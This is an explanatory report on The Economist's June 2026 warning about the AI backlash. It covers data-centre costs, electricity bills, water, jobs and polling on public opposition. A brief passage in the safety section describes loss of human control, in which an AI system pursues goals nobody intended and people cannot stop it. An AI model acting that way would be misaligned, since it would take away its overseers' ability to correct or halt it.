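# The Economist's June 2026 warning that criticism of AI could stop investment and projects

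## What did The Economist warn of, and what is being built?

On 25 June 2026 The Economist, a British weekly newspaper, published a leader (an unsigned editorial that gives the newspaper's own opinion) titled "The AI backlash is only getting started". The newspaper warned that public opposition to artificial intelligence was growing, and that stopping AI projects or regulating the technology too heavily could prevent large economic and scientific gains. Much of the opposition concerns the AI buildout, meaning the construction of data centres, power supply and chip capacity for training and running AI.

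The Economist (2026) listed the leader first in the contents of its 27 June print issue, which also carried an article headed "Democrats and Republicans agree: AI is scary". The cover showed a robot with a spear through its head, according to *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* in Platformer, an American technology newsletter.

On 26 June, Johannes Stenlund (2026) summarised the leader in *AI-kritiken växer i styrka* ("Criticism of AI is growing stronger") for Realtid, a Swedish business news site. The account below of The Economist's argument relies mainly on that short summary, so some of the emphasis may be Stenlund's. Marina Freiman (2026) covered the leader on 30 June for MigNews, a Russian-language Israeli site, and gives much the same outline without figures.

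### The warning as Realtid reported it

Stenlund writes that opposition to AI is growing quickly across the Western world, with the United States at its centre, and has become a more important political question. Protests in the United States have stopped data-centre projects worth nearly $100bn in total, and around 40% of voters would ban AI in most industries. Stenlund attributes the 40% figure to unnamed opinion polls and gives no source for the $100bn.

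The only example outside America is South Korea, where Samsung employees demanded higher pay after the company's profits from AI-related chips rose sharply. That is weak evidence of a backlash "across the West", and the employees wanted a bigger share of the money from AI rather than less AI.

The Economist traces the opposition to fears about jobs, security and the environment, and Freiman adds fear for humanity's survival. On this view, the protests express a general mistrust of AI as well as local complaints. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly treats land-use disputes as a proxy for public anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. If that is right, a developer who fixes problems with noise and water supply may still face opposition.

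AI could raise productivity and economic growth, speed up the development of medicines, and make education and public services more efficient. In Stenlund's summary, the world risks losing these gains if investment stops or regulation goes too far. Another worry is that the West could lose its technological and military lead if the United States or Europe slows down while China keeps investing.

Put together, the warning is a chain of four claims:

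1. Criticism of AI is widespread.
2. The criticism stops projects.
3. Stopped projects reduce total investment in AI.
4. Reduced investment is costly.

Stenlund's headline and opening line are about stopped projects and missing investment, the middle of the chain. But The Economist argued for a gradual policy as much as it forecast cancelled construction. It proposed spreading AI's gains more widely, setting clear rules against concrete dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, collecting better statistics on AI's effects, and using AI more in public services.

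Each claim could be true and the next one false. People can dislike AI without ever going to a planning meeting. A developer who loses a site in one county can try the next, so a project can stop while total investment hardly changes. Opposition could also reduce investment even if spending rises every year, because the comparison that matters for the warning is with what would have been spent without opposition. Nobody can observe that amount directly. The cost depends on what happens to the lost capacity. A data centre that opens a year late in another state is a much smaller loss than one that never opens.

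### What an AI data centre contains

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) defines a data centre as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems. It typically contains servers, storage devices and network equipment.

Many data centres have little to do with AI and run services such as email, video streaming and online banking. Our World in Data uses International Energy Agency figures to estimate that AI-focused facilities account for about a third of the electricity data centres use worldwide, though it notes that the two kinds can't always be clearly separated. A count of stopped data centres may therefore include projects that have little to do with AI.

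AI data centres use far more power in a given space than ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia, a cabinet a little over two metres tall with a footprint of about half a square metre. It holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. The processors in one rack draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws around 10 kilowatts. Designers pack the chips this tightly so that they can exchange data quickly.

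Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Fans cannot remove it fast enough, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, picks up heat, and passes it to a separate stream of water. The water carries the heat out of the server rooms to large cooling units outdoors. Backup generators, usually diesel, supply electricity during power cuts. Plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, which Amazon and the AI company Anthropic are developing, include 238 of them.

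Epoch AI uses the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, as an example. It covers 875 acres and needs about one gigawatt (GW) of power, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Epoch AI estimates the cost of construction and computing equipment at $32bn and the building time at around two years. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

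### Who pays

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. A paper for the South Dakota Legislature attributes most of the world's hyperscale capacity to four of them: Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers is called capital expenditure, or capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined capex guidance for 2026 at $720–740bn. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the year's total is nearly three times the 2024 level.

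Until recently these companies could pay for construction with cash from their ordinary business, but that is getting harder. Epoch AI found that, for the four companies plus Oracle, cash from operations grew about 23% a year from spring 2023 to early 2026, while capex grew about 70% a year. If those rates continued, the group's capex would exceed its operating cash from around the third quarter of 2026, though this is a simple extrapolation and the date differs by company. Amazon's capex already exceeds its operating cash. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that its free cash flow (operating cash minus capex) fell from $14.8bn to minus $42.4bn in a year.

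Borrowing fills the gap, including more than $100bn of hyperscaler bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS also describes a less visible route, in which a hyperscaler and its partners set up a separate company to buy or build the data centre with some money from investors and a lot of debt. The hyperscaler usually keeps a minority stake and signs a long lease, and the rent pays off the debt. Private credit funds and other institutions hold most of that debt, which stays largely off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

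Such deals matter for testing the warning because the hyperscaler pays rent over many years instead of capex up front, so capex figures miss part of the buildout. A project can also fail because lenders no longer want to finance it, even if nobody has protested against it.

### Why it needs land, power and water

Electricity decides where these buildings go, though its price is a fairly small part of the reason. Epoch AI modelled the annual cost of a typical 1 GW facility in the United States at about $8.5bn, with purchase costs spread over the life of the equipment. It assumed that the computing equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, that cooling and other building systems add 14% to energy use, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Those inputs put electricity at about $0.6bn a year, or 7% of the total. The lifespan of the equipment matters far more. If the servers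 and networking last only three years, the annual cost rises to about $13bn; if they last seven, it falls to about $7bn. A company with that much money in fast-ageing chips can afford expensive power but cannot easily wait for it.

A data centre's distance from its users hardly matters. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Developers can therefore look for sites across most of a continent, which makes it easier to replace one that residents have blocked, but few places can supply a gigawatt of power. Many of the largest American projects are in the Midwest and the South, where natural gas is plentiful and, in Epoch AI's judgement, there is less red tape.

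A large site normally needs a grid connection, which is the approval and equipment that let it draw power from the electricity network. The developer asks the utility or grid operator for a maximum amount of power, which has to cover the computers, the cooling and a safety margin. These connections are scarce, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, describes them as a bottleneck that has pushed AI companies towards generating their own electricity on site, typically from natural gas. Elon Musk's company xAI used this method to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

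Even so, demand on the grid is rising quickly. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres of every kind used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024. Their central projection for 2030 is 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. They based the projection on planned shipments of computing equipment and deliberately left out any large change in regulation or in the grid power available, so it in effect assumes none of the backlash that The Economist warned about.

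The land has to hold the server buildings, outdoor cooling equipment, substations that lower the voltage, and sometimes a power plant. Water use depends on the cooling design. One common design sends the heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest, so the site has to keep replacing the lost water. The other common design blows outside air over refrigerator coils, which evaporates no water and lets the site reuse much more of it.

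### Which approvals it depends on

A data centre developer in the United States needs consent from several bodies, which vary from place to place. Local land-use rules usually come first. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, by the builders' trade association AGC, describes an early review of whether the site's zoning allows a data centre. If it does not, the developer needs the local authority to rezone the land, which means changing what anyone may build there. The authority may also require a conditional or special use permit, public hearings, and approval of a detailed site plan.

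Approval can take longer than construction. The Maryland Tech Council, in *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), gives 12 to 24 months for a rezoning in Maryland, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan, 6 to 9 for a site plan and 1 to 2 for a building permit. With the other steps in the council's chart, including a sketch plan that only some projects need, the shortest times add up to four years if none overlap, about twice the building time at Abilene. The council is an industry body and has some reason to emphasize delays, but its chart shows how much time a developer saves by finding land that already has the right zoning.

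Other authorities regulate power, air and water. According to the State of Minnesota, a data centre there that draws on its own well or on surface water needs an individual permit, and a town that supplies water to a data centre may need to have its existing permit amended. Federal agencies are involved mostly through the power supply. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* that a new gas pipeline connection may need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and that some kinds of power plant need permits from that commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Army Corps of Engineers.

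Some of these decisions are much more open to the public than others. A paper for the Utah Legislature describes the process there. Draft air-quality approvals get at least 30 days of public comment, and anyone can request a hearing. Applications for water rights have a 20-day protest period. Air monitoring before construction can add about a year for some projects, and a contested permit can add more time. By contrast, arrangements for supplying electricity to a very large site generally involve no formal public comment.

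## What do the critics object to?

Stenlund's summary of the leader lists three fears, about jobs, safety and the environment. It omits electricity bills, the complaint supported by the most data. Fortune (2026) names electricity costs as one reason AI has recently fallen in opinion polls. People who live near proposed sites also object to noise, lost farmland and secrecy.

### Electricity bills

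The average price of electricity for American households rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it from 2019 to 2024, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). This review of the research, which Columbia University published with support from Google.org, lists many causes besides data centres. Utilities are replacing old equipment, repairing storm damage and protecting lines against wildfires. Wildfire-related costs alone account for about 17% of the revenue that California's utilities need to collect.

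Some of the added cost comes through the wholesale market, where utilities buy power. Grid operators call on the cheapest power plants first, and the last plant they need sets the price for all of them. In 2025 the fuel and other running costs of an American coal-fired unit averaged about $31 per megawatt-hour, against $47 for gas and $356 for oil. When a data centre's demand forces the operator to start a more expensive plant, every buyer in that market pays the higher price for that hour.

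Those cost figures come from *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026). For each hour from 2021 to September 2025, they calculated the cheapest way for each region's coal, gas and oil plants to meet demand, then repeated the calculation without the electricity that data centres probably used. They estimated that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide. The range is wide because nobody publishes how hard data centres run their machines, so they had to try several assumptions.

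The increase varies widely by region, which the national figure does not show. In the middle scenarios, it is about $5 per MWh, or more than 10%, in the region that includes northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centres. Texas has the second-largest amount of data-centre capacity, but its increase is under $1, probably because the state has built so much new generation.

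In one middle scenario, Kay and colleagues calculate that buyers, including data centres, paid $34.4bn more for power over the whole period. About $21.8bn of that covered the cost of generating extra electricity, and the other $12.6bn was additional profit for power plants. More than half of this profit arose in areas where regulators set prices according to cost, and Kay and colleagues expect customers there to get it back eventually.

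Capacity payments are a separate charge. In some regions, power plants receive them for promising to be available in a future year, whether or not they run. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, runs the largest market for these payments. Its price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and would have risen further without temporary price caps.

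PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4bn, or 46%, of the charges in the last four auctions to data centres, Utility Dive reports. The data centres' share came to $10.48 per MWh in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the wholesale price of power (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 a month of this if its utility passed on the full amount. Part of the money pays for data centres that don't exist yet, because the auctions cover forecast as well as current demand. If developers cancel those projects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

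New power lines and substations add to bills more slowly. Regulators usually let a utility charge its customers as a group for what it spends on equipment, plus a return for its investors. A data centre may pay for its own substation while all customers share the cost of the larger lines that supply it. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an estimate that customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3bn in 2024 for transmission projects that connect data centres. The equipment lasts 40 to 50 years, so other customers could be left paying for it if demand from data centres disappears.

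A large new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility spends $1bn a year to supply 10 million MWh, an average of $100 each, and a data centre then buys another 2 million. If serving the data centre costs $150m a year, the average falls to about $96, but if it costs $300m, the average rises to about $108. The average falls whenever the new customer costs less per MWh to serve than existing customers do, which is most likely where the grid has spare capacity. The Californian utility PG&E uses only about 45% of its grid's capacity, and one study in the Columbia review estimates that each additional gigawatt of data centres there could cut household bills by 1% to 2%.

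Even then, households benefit only if the data centre pays at least what it costs to serve. Critics of the utilities point out that many data centres buy power under confidential contracts, often at a discount, so outsiders can't check whether they pay enough. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, describes another way households can lose the savings. Some utilities ask regulators to set prices by dividing up-to-date costs by older, lower sales figures, which makes the price too high.

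Food & Water Watch, an American campaign group, makes the stronger claim that extra demand in New York will raise prices regardless of who pays for new infrastructure, because all New Yorkers buy from the same wholesale market. This mechanism is real, so a company's offer to pay for its own power lines would not remove the whole effect. But higher prices are less certain than the group suggests. From 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, and in some states prices fell after adjusting for inflation, because utilities could spread fixed costs over more sales. That pattern may be weakening, since prices in Virginia and Texas, which had both fallen in real terms, rose faster than inflation in 2025.

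Studies of what customers actually paid have mostly found small effects so far:

- A working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimates that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh and industrial prices by $5.40 at the utilities it covers, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. The residential figure is about $1.50 a month for the same 900-kilowatt-hour household.
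- An MIT working paper puts the increase in residential rates at 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the average price in July 2026, that is around $3.40 a month.
- A Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in retail rates after a first data centre arrived in a county. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy report, cautions that the result covers only some counties and needs more work.

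A few dollars a month is a small share of the recent rise in bills, but it matters more to some households than others. About 24% of American households could not pay an electricity bill in full in 2024. A study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) found that lower-income rural households bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

### The forecast of a 6% to 29% rise

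The larger numbers in the debate are mostly forecasts. One of the best known, from North Carolina State University and four partner institutions, is that data centres and cryptocurrency mining will raise electricity costs by 6% to 29% nationally by 2030, and by up to 57% in some regions. NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) describes how the researchers divided the grid of the 48 contiguous states into 26 connected regions. They then used a computer model to find the cheapest combination of power plants to build and run to meet demand, hour by hour, within existing laws. They varied the growth in demand, the price of natural gas and other conditions, and the 6% and 29% are the lowest and highest national results.

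The university's press release mentions power bills in its headline, but the study measured wholesale prices. A household's bill also includes local wires, maintenance and other charges, so a 29% rise in wholesale costs would raise the bill by a smaller percentage. Cryptocurrency mining accounts for some of the effect. Spreading new data centres more widely would reduce the worst regional increases, in places like Virginia, but would hardly change the national average.

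Kay and colleagues reached broadly similar results with a different model. They estimate that wholesale prices could rise by about 20% by 2028 if developers build a moderate share of the planned data centres, and by about 50% if nearly all of them are built and heavily used. They call the most extreme version of the second case highly improbable. Their model takes announced power plants as given, so it doesn't allow for investors building more in response to high prices. The assumption is reasonable over two or three years, since new plants often wait longer than five years for a grid connection, but the model probably overstates the price rise over a longer period.

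So the complaint about bills does little to explain what most Americans pay today. It is much stronger in the PJM states, and stronger everywhere as a worry about the next few years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects data centres to account for more than 40% of the growth in American electricity demand over the next five years (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

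### Water, noise and air

Water is the most common objection to individual projects. The research firm Heatmap Pro found it in press coverage of more than 40% of the data centres contested in 2025, more often than energy use or electricity prices. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, reports the figure.

Sites that use cooling towers can lose a lot of water. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a campus that produces one gigawatt of heat and removes all of it by evaporation would lose about 36 million litres a day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. Air cooling would reduce the loss to almost zero but use more electricity. The problem is local, because losing that much water could be serious for a town that relies on one aquifer but would barely affect national water use.

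Opponents of the Mayberry data centre in San Marcos, Texas, were worried about the Edwards Aquifer and the spring-fed San Marcos River, which some residents consider sacred. A national average for water use would not reassure them. After an initial defeat, the developer made stricter commitments on water use, but the city council still rejected the project in February 2026.

Noise is even more local. It comes mainly from cooling fans and generators. In open air, the sound from a single machine drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a hum of 60 decibels at 100 metres would be about 40 decibels at a kilometre. A large campus has hundreds of machines spread over a wide area, so the sound fades more slowly close to the fence. The noise can be a constant nuisance for people in the nearest houses, but it can't be heard a few kilometres away.

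Backup generators and gas-fired power plants emit fine particles that damage the lungs and heart, both nearby and farther away. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico proposed a data-centre campus with its own 3,500-megawatt gas plant, which would have been the second-largest in the United States. A Harvard research group estimated that the plant would emit 326 tonnes of fine particles a year and cause $625m in health costs over time. These are modelled figures for a plant that nobody has built, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, released them three days before the county voted. Still, the plant would have been an unusually large source of pollution, and most data centres have nothing comparable on site.

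Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the relevant figure is the national total. Kay and colleagues estimate that by 2025 data centres were responsible for 5 to 16 million additional tons a month. Using a moderate estimate of $51 in damage per ton, they put the cost at $3bn to $9.7bn a year. The NC State study projects that the power sector's emissions in 2030 could be up to 28% higher than without growth in data centres.

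That 28% is the top of a range, and it depends partly on gas prices. Cheap gas lowers emissions at first, because gas plants replace coal plants. But once the gas plants are busy, the remaining coal plants supply data centres' extra demand. When gas is expensive, wind and solar meet more of the new demand. The researchers found that restoring federal incentives for renewable electricity would reduce both emissions and costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Powering Data Centers with Clean Energy Could Avoid Trillions* makes a similar case from its own modelling, but estimates much greater damage. The group campaigns for clean energy, and it acknowledges that future demand is very uncertain.

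### Jobs

People who worry about jobs usually fear that AI will do work that people now do. The best recent evidence is mixed, and most of the bad news concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses, but employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

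French data support the same conclusion. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in total employment. This would be expected if companies were using AI to avoid hiring beginners while keeping their existing staff. It would also explain why fear of AI is more widespread than layoffs.

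Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) on the news site Head Topics. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job market may explain much of the decline. That explanation is less convincing for the American and French studies, because both found a difference between exposed and less exposed work. But the difference could have causes other than AI, since many of the exposed jobs are in industries such as software, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

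The evidence therefore gives some support to fears for beginners' jobs, but little so far to fears of mass unemployment. All three studies use past data, and AI is improving quickly, so they are of little use for predicting the next few years.

Critics also object that data centres bring very few local jobs. Kay and colleagues cite Gargano and Giacoletti (2025), who found that state incentives influence where companies build and invest, but without a matching increase in local technology jobs. For a town deciding whether to accept a data centre, this may matter more than AI's effect on office work.

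### The pay dispute at Samsung

The Samsung employees' demand for a share of the AI chip profits belongs with the objections about jobs, although the workers did not fear losing theirs. Stenlund's summary covers only the demand, not what the workers threatened or how the dispute ended.

Samsung's workers and the San Marcos residents trying to stop a data centre have almost opposite interests. If the buildout slowed, Samsung would sell fewer chips and have less profit to share with its workers.

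A dispute like this could still hold up the buildout, since a long strike at a major chipmaker would delay deliveries. But the company can end it by paying workers more, which would not satisfy someone who thinks AI is dangerous or doesn't want a data centre next door. The case therefore supports the leader's proposal to spread AI's gains more widely.

### Safety

People often mix together two worries under "safety", though someone could take either one seriously and dismiss the other. The first is misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, such as breaking into computer systems or developing a biological weapon. The second is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues goals nobody intended and people can't stop it.

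Misuse and loss of control also call for different responses. Companies can reduce misuse by refusing dangerous requests, checking who their customers are and limiting access to the most capable models. These measures don't help much if the danger comes from the system itself. The Economist's proposed rules against cyberattacks and biological threats mainly address misuse. The fear for humanity's survival that Freiman mentions is closer to loss of control.

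Governments and researchers have discussed these dangers for years. Kleinman (2026), in *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*, recalls that the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, concentrated on the most serious threats from the most powerful AI. By September 2026 the debate had moved on to slowing AI down. Axios (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown that month and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Because some of the people calling for a slowdown ran AI companies, it is hard to treat concern about safety as simple hostility to the technology.

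Safety objections are harder for developers to address than the others. A developer can change a cooling system or pay for a power line, but a better design won't satisfy someone who opposes a data centre because they want AI to develop more slowly.

### What local opponents talk about

If The Economist is right that data-centre protests express a wider mistrust of AI, opponents should voice that mistrust. Gutierrez's study is the most detailed examination of whether they do. He identified 46 American projects that were cancelled or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026 mainly because of community opposition. He studied seven of them closely, gathering nearly 500 documents, including council minutes, campaign material and news reports, and using a language model to help sort the arguments by theme.

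The critics' arguments fall into five groups: pressure on water and infrastructure, loss of farmland and nature, public health, the cost and reliability of electricity, and lack of transparency. Most disputes involved three or four of these. Pressure on water and other resources came up in nearly every case, but lack of transparency was the main theme in four of the seven.

Opponents were angry about confidentiality agreements between developers and local officials, and about companies that hid who would use the building. In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google hid its identity behind a shell company called Deep Meadow Ventures for nearly six months. Opposition grew quickly after a local broadcaster identified Google in July 2025. In Peculiar, Missouri, the city's board unanimously approved a project, then banned it six months later because of a confidentiality agreement between the city, the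 developer and an unnamed future user.

Suspicion wasn't always well founded. In Monroe County, Georgia, residents complained about a secret agreement, but it concerned a different Google project and the county had refused to sign it.

Either secrecy or water can rank as the leading motive, depending on the method of counting. Heatmap Pro counted how many disputes mentioned each issue, and water came first. Gutierrez measured how much of the argument each theme took up in seven well-documented cases. He chose the cases for their variety, so finding the pattern in four of them is weak evidence of how common it is across the country. The 46 projects also include only those that opponents stopped or stalled. People who fought a data centre and lost may have had other reasons, and they may have been poorer. Only two of the 46 projects were in areas that the Environmental Protection Agency flags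 for their high share of low-income residents.

The five groups include neither fear of losing work to AI nor fear of AI itself. This is some evidence that local protests are not mainly about AI, but it is not very strong, because a planning board can reject a project for its water use or its effect on neighbouring land, but generally not because AI might put accountants out of work. A resident who worries about job losses therefore has good reason to talk about water instead. In six of the seven cases, speakers also raised the project's effects on the region, the state or the whole electricity grid.

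## How many people oppose AI, and do they vote on it?

The Economist's warning starts from the claim that criticism of AI is widespread, and polls from 2026 support it. But summaries of the editorial also say that about 40% of voters would ban AI in most industries, which is probably misleading. When pollsters offer a ban alongside other policies, closer to a fifth of Americans choose it. Far more want AI to develop more slowly or would oppose a data centre in their area. Yet in June only about one voter in twenty named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues.

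### Where the 40% figure comes from

Stenlund applies the figure to American voters, but ZN.ua's *Бунт проти технологій* ("Revolt against technology"), a Ukrainian summary of The Economist's coverage, applies it to voters across the West. The summary is also inconsistent about what those voters want. Its introduction mentions a complete ban on "new technologies", while its main text mentions a ban on AI in most industries. InternetUA's *Бунт проти технологій* (2026) reproduces the main text.

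The most likely source of the "almost 40%" in the Ukrainian introduction is a poll by The Argument, an American opinion magazine. The poll covered 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, about three weeks before the leader appeared (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It asked whether they would support a ban on AI replacing human workers in various professions. The Argument's *Americans want artisanal code* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents only for software engineering, by 44% to 41%. Voters split evenly on manufacturing, at 44% each, and opposed bans in many other professions by ten points or more. If a similar share of voters had no opinion on those professions, support was at most about 37% to 39%, which would fit the "almost 40%".

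This is still a guess. Neither summary names the poll, and The Economist's own regular survey with YouGov could have included a similar question. If the guess is right, Stenlund was correct to apply the number to Americans, because The Argument polled only Americans.

A ban on replacing workers would also be much narrower than a ban on AI, since an employer could obey it and still give every worker a chatbot. And 40% support for a ban in each of most industries doesn't show how many voters want bans in most industries. Suppose every voter in a poll about ten industries wants to protect exactly four, with the choices spread evenly across the ten. Each industry would show 40% support, but no voter would favour bans in most of them. Real preferences probably overlap much more than this, so some voters do want bans nearly everywhere.

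Jain reports that voters in the same poll oppose bans in most industries. That is compatible with 40% support, which is a large minority.

Averaged across the professions, support for bans was 9.5 points higher among voters aged 18 to 29 than among those aged 45 to 64. The Argument suggests that this is because people early in their careers have more at stake, which fits the employment studies that found most of the negative effects among young workers.

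Support for a ban on AI is lower when pollsters offer alternatives. In early June, the polling firm Verasight gave 1,000 Americans a list of policies and asked them to tick every one they wanted from state or federal policymakers. A ban on the use of AI was ticked by 17.7%, compared with 37.3% for free retraining and 8.7% for doing nothing, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026).

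The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey that made 1,007 likely voters choose between two policies at a time. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute is an advocacy group that favours regulation, so it has an interest in showing that standards are popular, and a forced choice doesn't identify people who would like both policies. But the 21% support for a ban is close to Verasight's figure, which came from a very different kind of question.

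### Concern about AI and its pace

In 2021, 37% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By 2026, 52% were, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Pew asked the same question each time, so a change of wording can't explain the rise. Adults under 30 are now slightly more worried than average, at 55%, mainly because they think AI will take jobs.

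How hostile the public looks depends on which answers a pollster offers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of five recent surveys, reports that 37% of people chose the middle answer in Pew's latest survey, which left only 9% who were more excited than concerned. When ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society, almost everyone picked a side, with 57% choosing bad and 42% good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

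Two other polls fall in between. An NBC News poll in March found that 26% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively, The Washington Times (2026) reports. In its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), the polling firm Echelon Insights reports that 36% of 1,012 likely voters thought AI would be more helpful for humanity, 43% thought it would be more harmful, and 20% were unsure.

Across these four polls, the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, but the negative share only from 43% to 57%. Many people with a mildly good opinion of AI seem to choose a neutral answer when one is offered, while most critics still answer negatively. Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys, so that finding doesn't depend on wording.

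Majorities are larger when polls ask about the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or wanted it to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly.

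Most Republicans and most Democrats think AI is advancing too quickly. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats held this view in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The parties differ more over how dangerous AI is. By September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered its risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

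Someone who says AI is moving too fast hasn't endorsed any particular policy. Krugman (2026), in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which only 28% wanted AI to go full speed ahead. He says the rest wanted it slowed or stopped, temporarily or permanently. That group would include both people who want a few months of extra testing and people who want AI gone, and they would disagree about almost any bill in Congress.

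The AP-NORC poll also asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The Economist's worry that a slowdown would let China catch up therefore concerns a goal that a little under half of Americans rate highly.

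### A data centre nearby

Opposition to AI is strongest when pollsters ask about data centres. In May Gallup found that 71% of Americans somewhat or strongly opposed one in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, Platformer reports.

Echelon Insights asked likely voters about eight kinds of development in their own community:

| Development | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon distribution centre | 68% | 24% |
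| Traditional factory, such as cars or steel | 67% | 24% |
| Solar farm | 66% | 26% |
| Wind farm | 61% | 30% |
| Chip factory | 49% | 35% |
| Data centre for digital services, such as search and video | 35% | 53% |
| Nuclear power plant | 34% | 57% |
| Data centre for AI | 27% | 62% |

Two-thirds of these voters would accept a steel or car factory, so they weren't against construction in general. Most of their opposition to data centres didn't depend on AI. A majority opposed a data centre for online searches and video streaming, and opposition was nine points higher when AI was mentioned instead. The effect of AI could be larger than that if some people now think of AI whenever they hear "data centre".

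In the same poll, 62% of voters opposed an AI data centre and 43% expected AI to be harmful for humanity, so at least 19% opposed the data centre without expecting that harm.

Many people oppose new data centres everywhere, not just near their homes. In the ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, about two-thirds opposed building them anywhere in the United States, and even more opposed one in their own community. This gives some support to The Economist's view that protests reflect a broader mistrust, although people could also oppose data centres everywhere because they expect them to raise electricity prices. A developer who leaves one county will therefore often find the same opinions in the next.

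Echelon Insights then checked whether information changed people's minds. Respondents judged whether six common criticisms were true, and 78% believed that data centres strain the power grid, while 74% believed that they use excessive amounts of local water. Respondents next rated six arguments in favour of data centres. The most persuasive was that they bring in billions in local tax revenue, which convinced 42%. Only 36% were convinced that the sites create thousands of well-paid jobs for local people.

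When the pollsters asked again about an AI data centre, support had risen from 27% to 31% and opposition had fallen from 62% to 58%. Respondents had just read as many criticisms as favourable arguments, so this isn't a fair test of an advertising campaign. But it gives developers little reason to expect that a few facts about tax revenue will win over a town that opposes a data centre.

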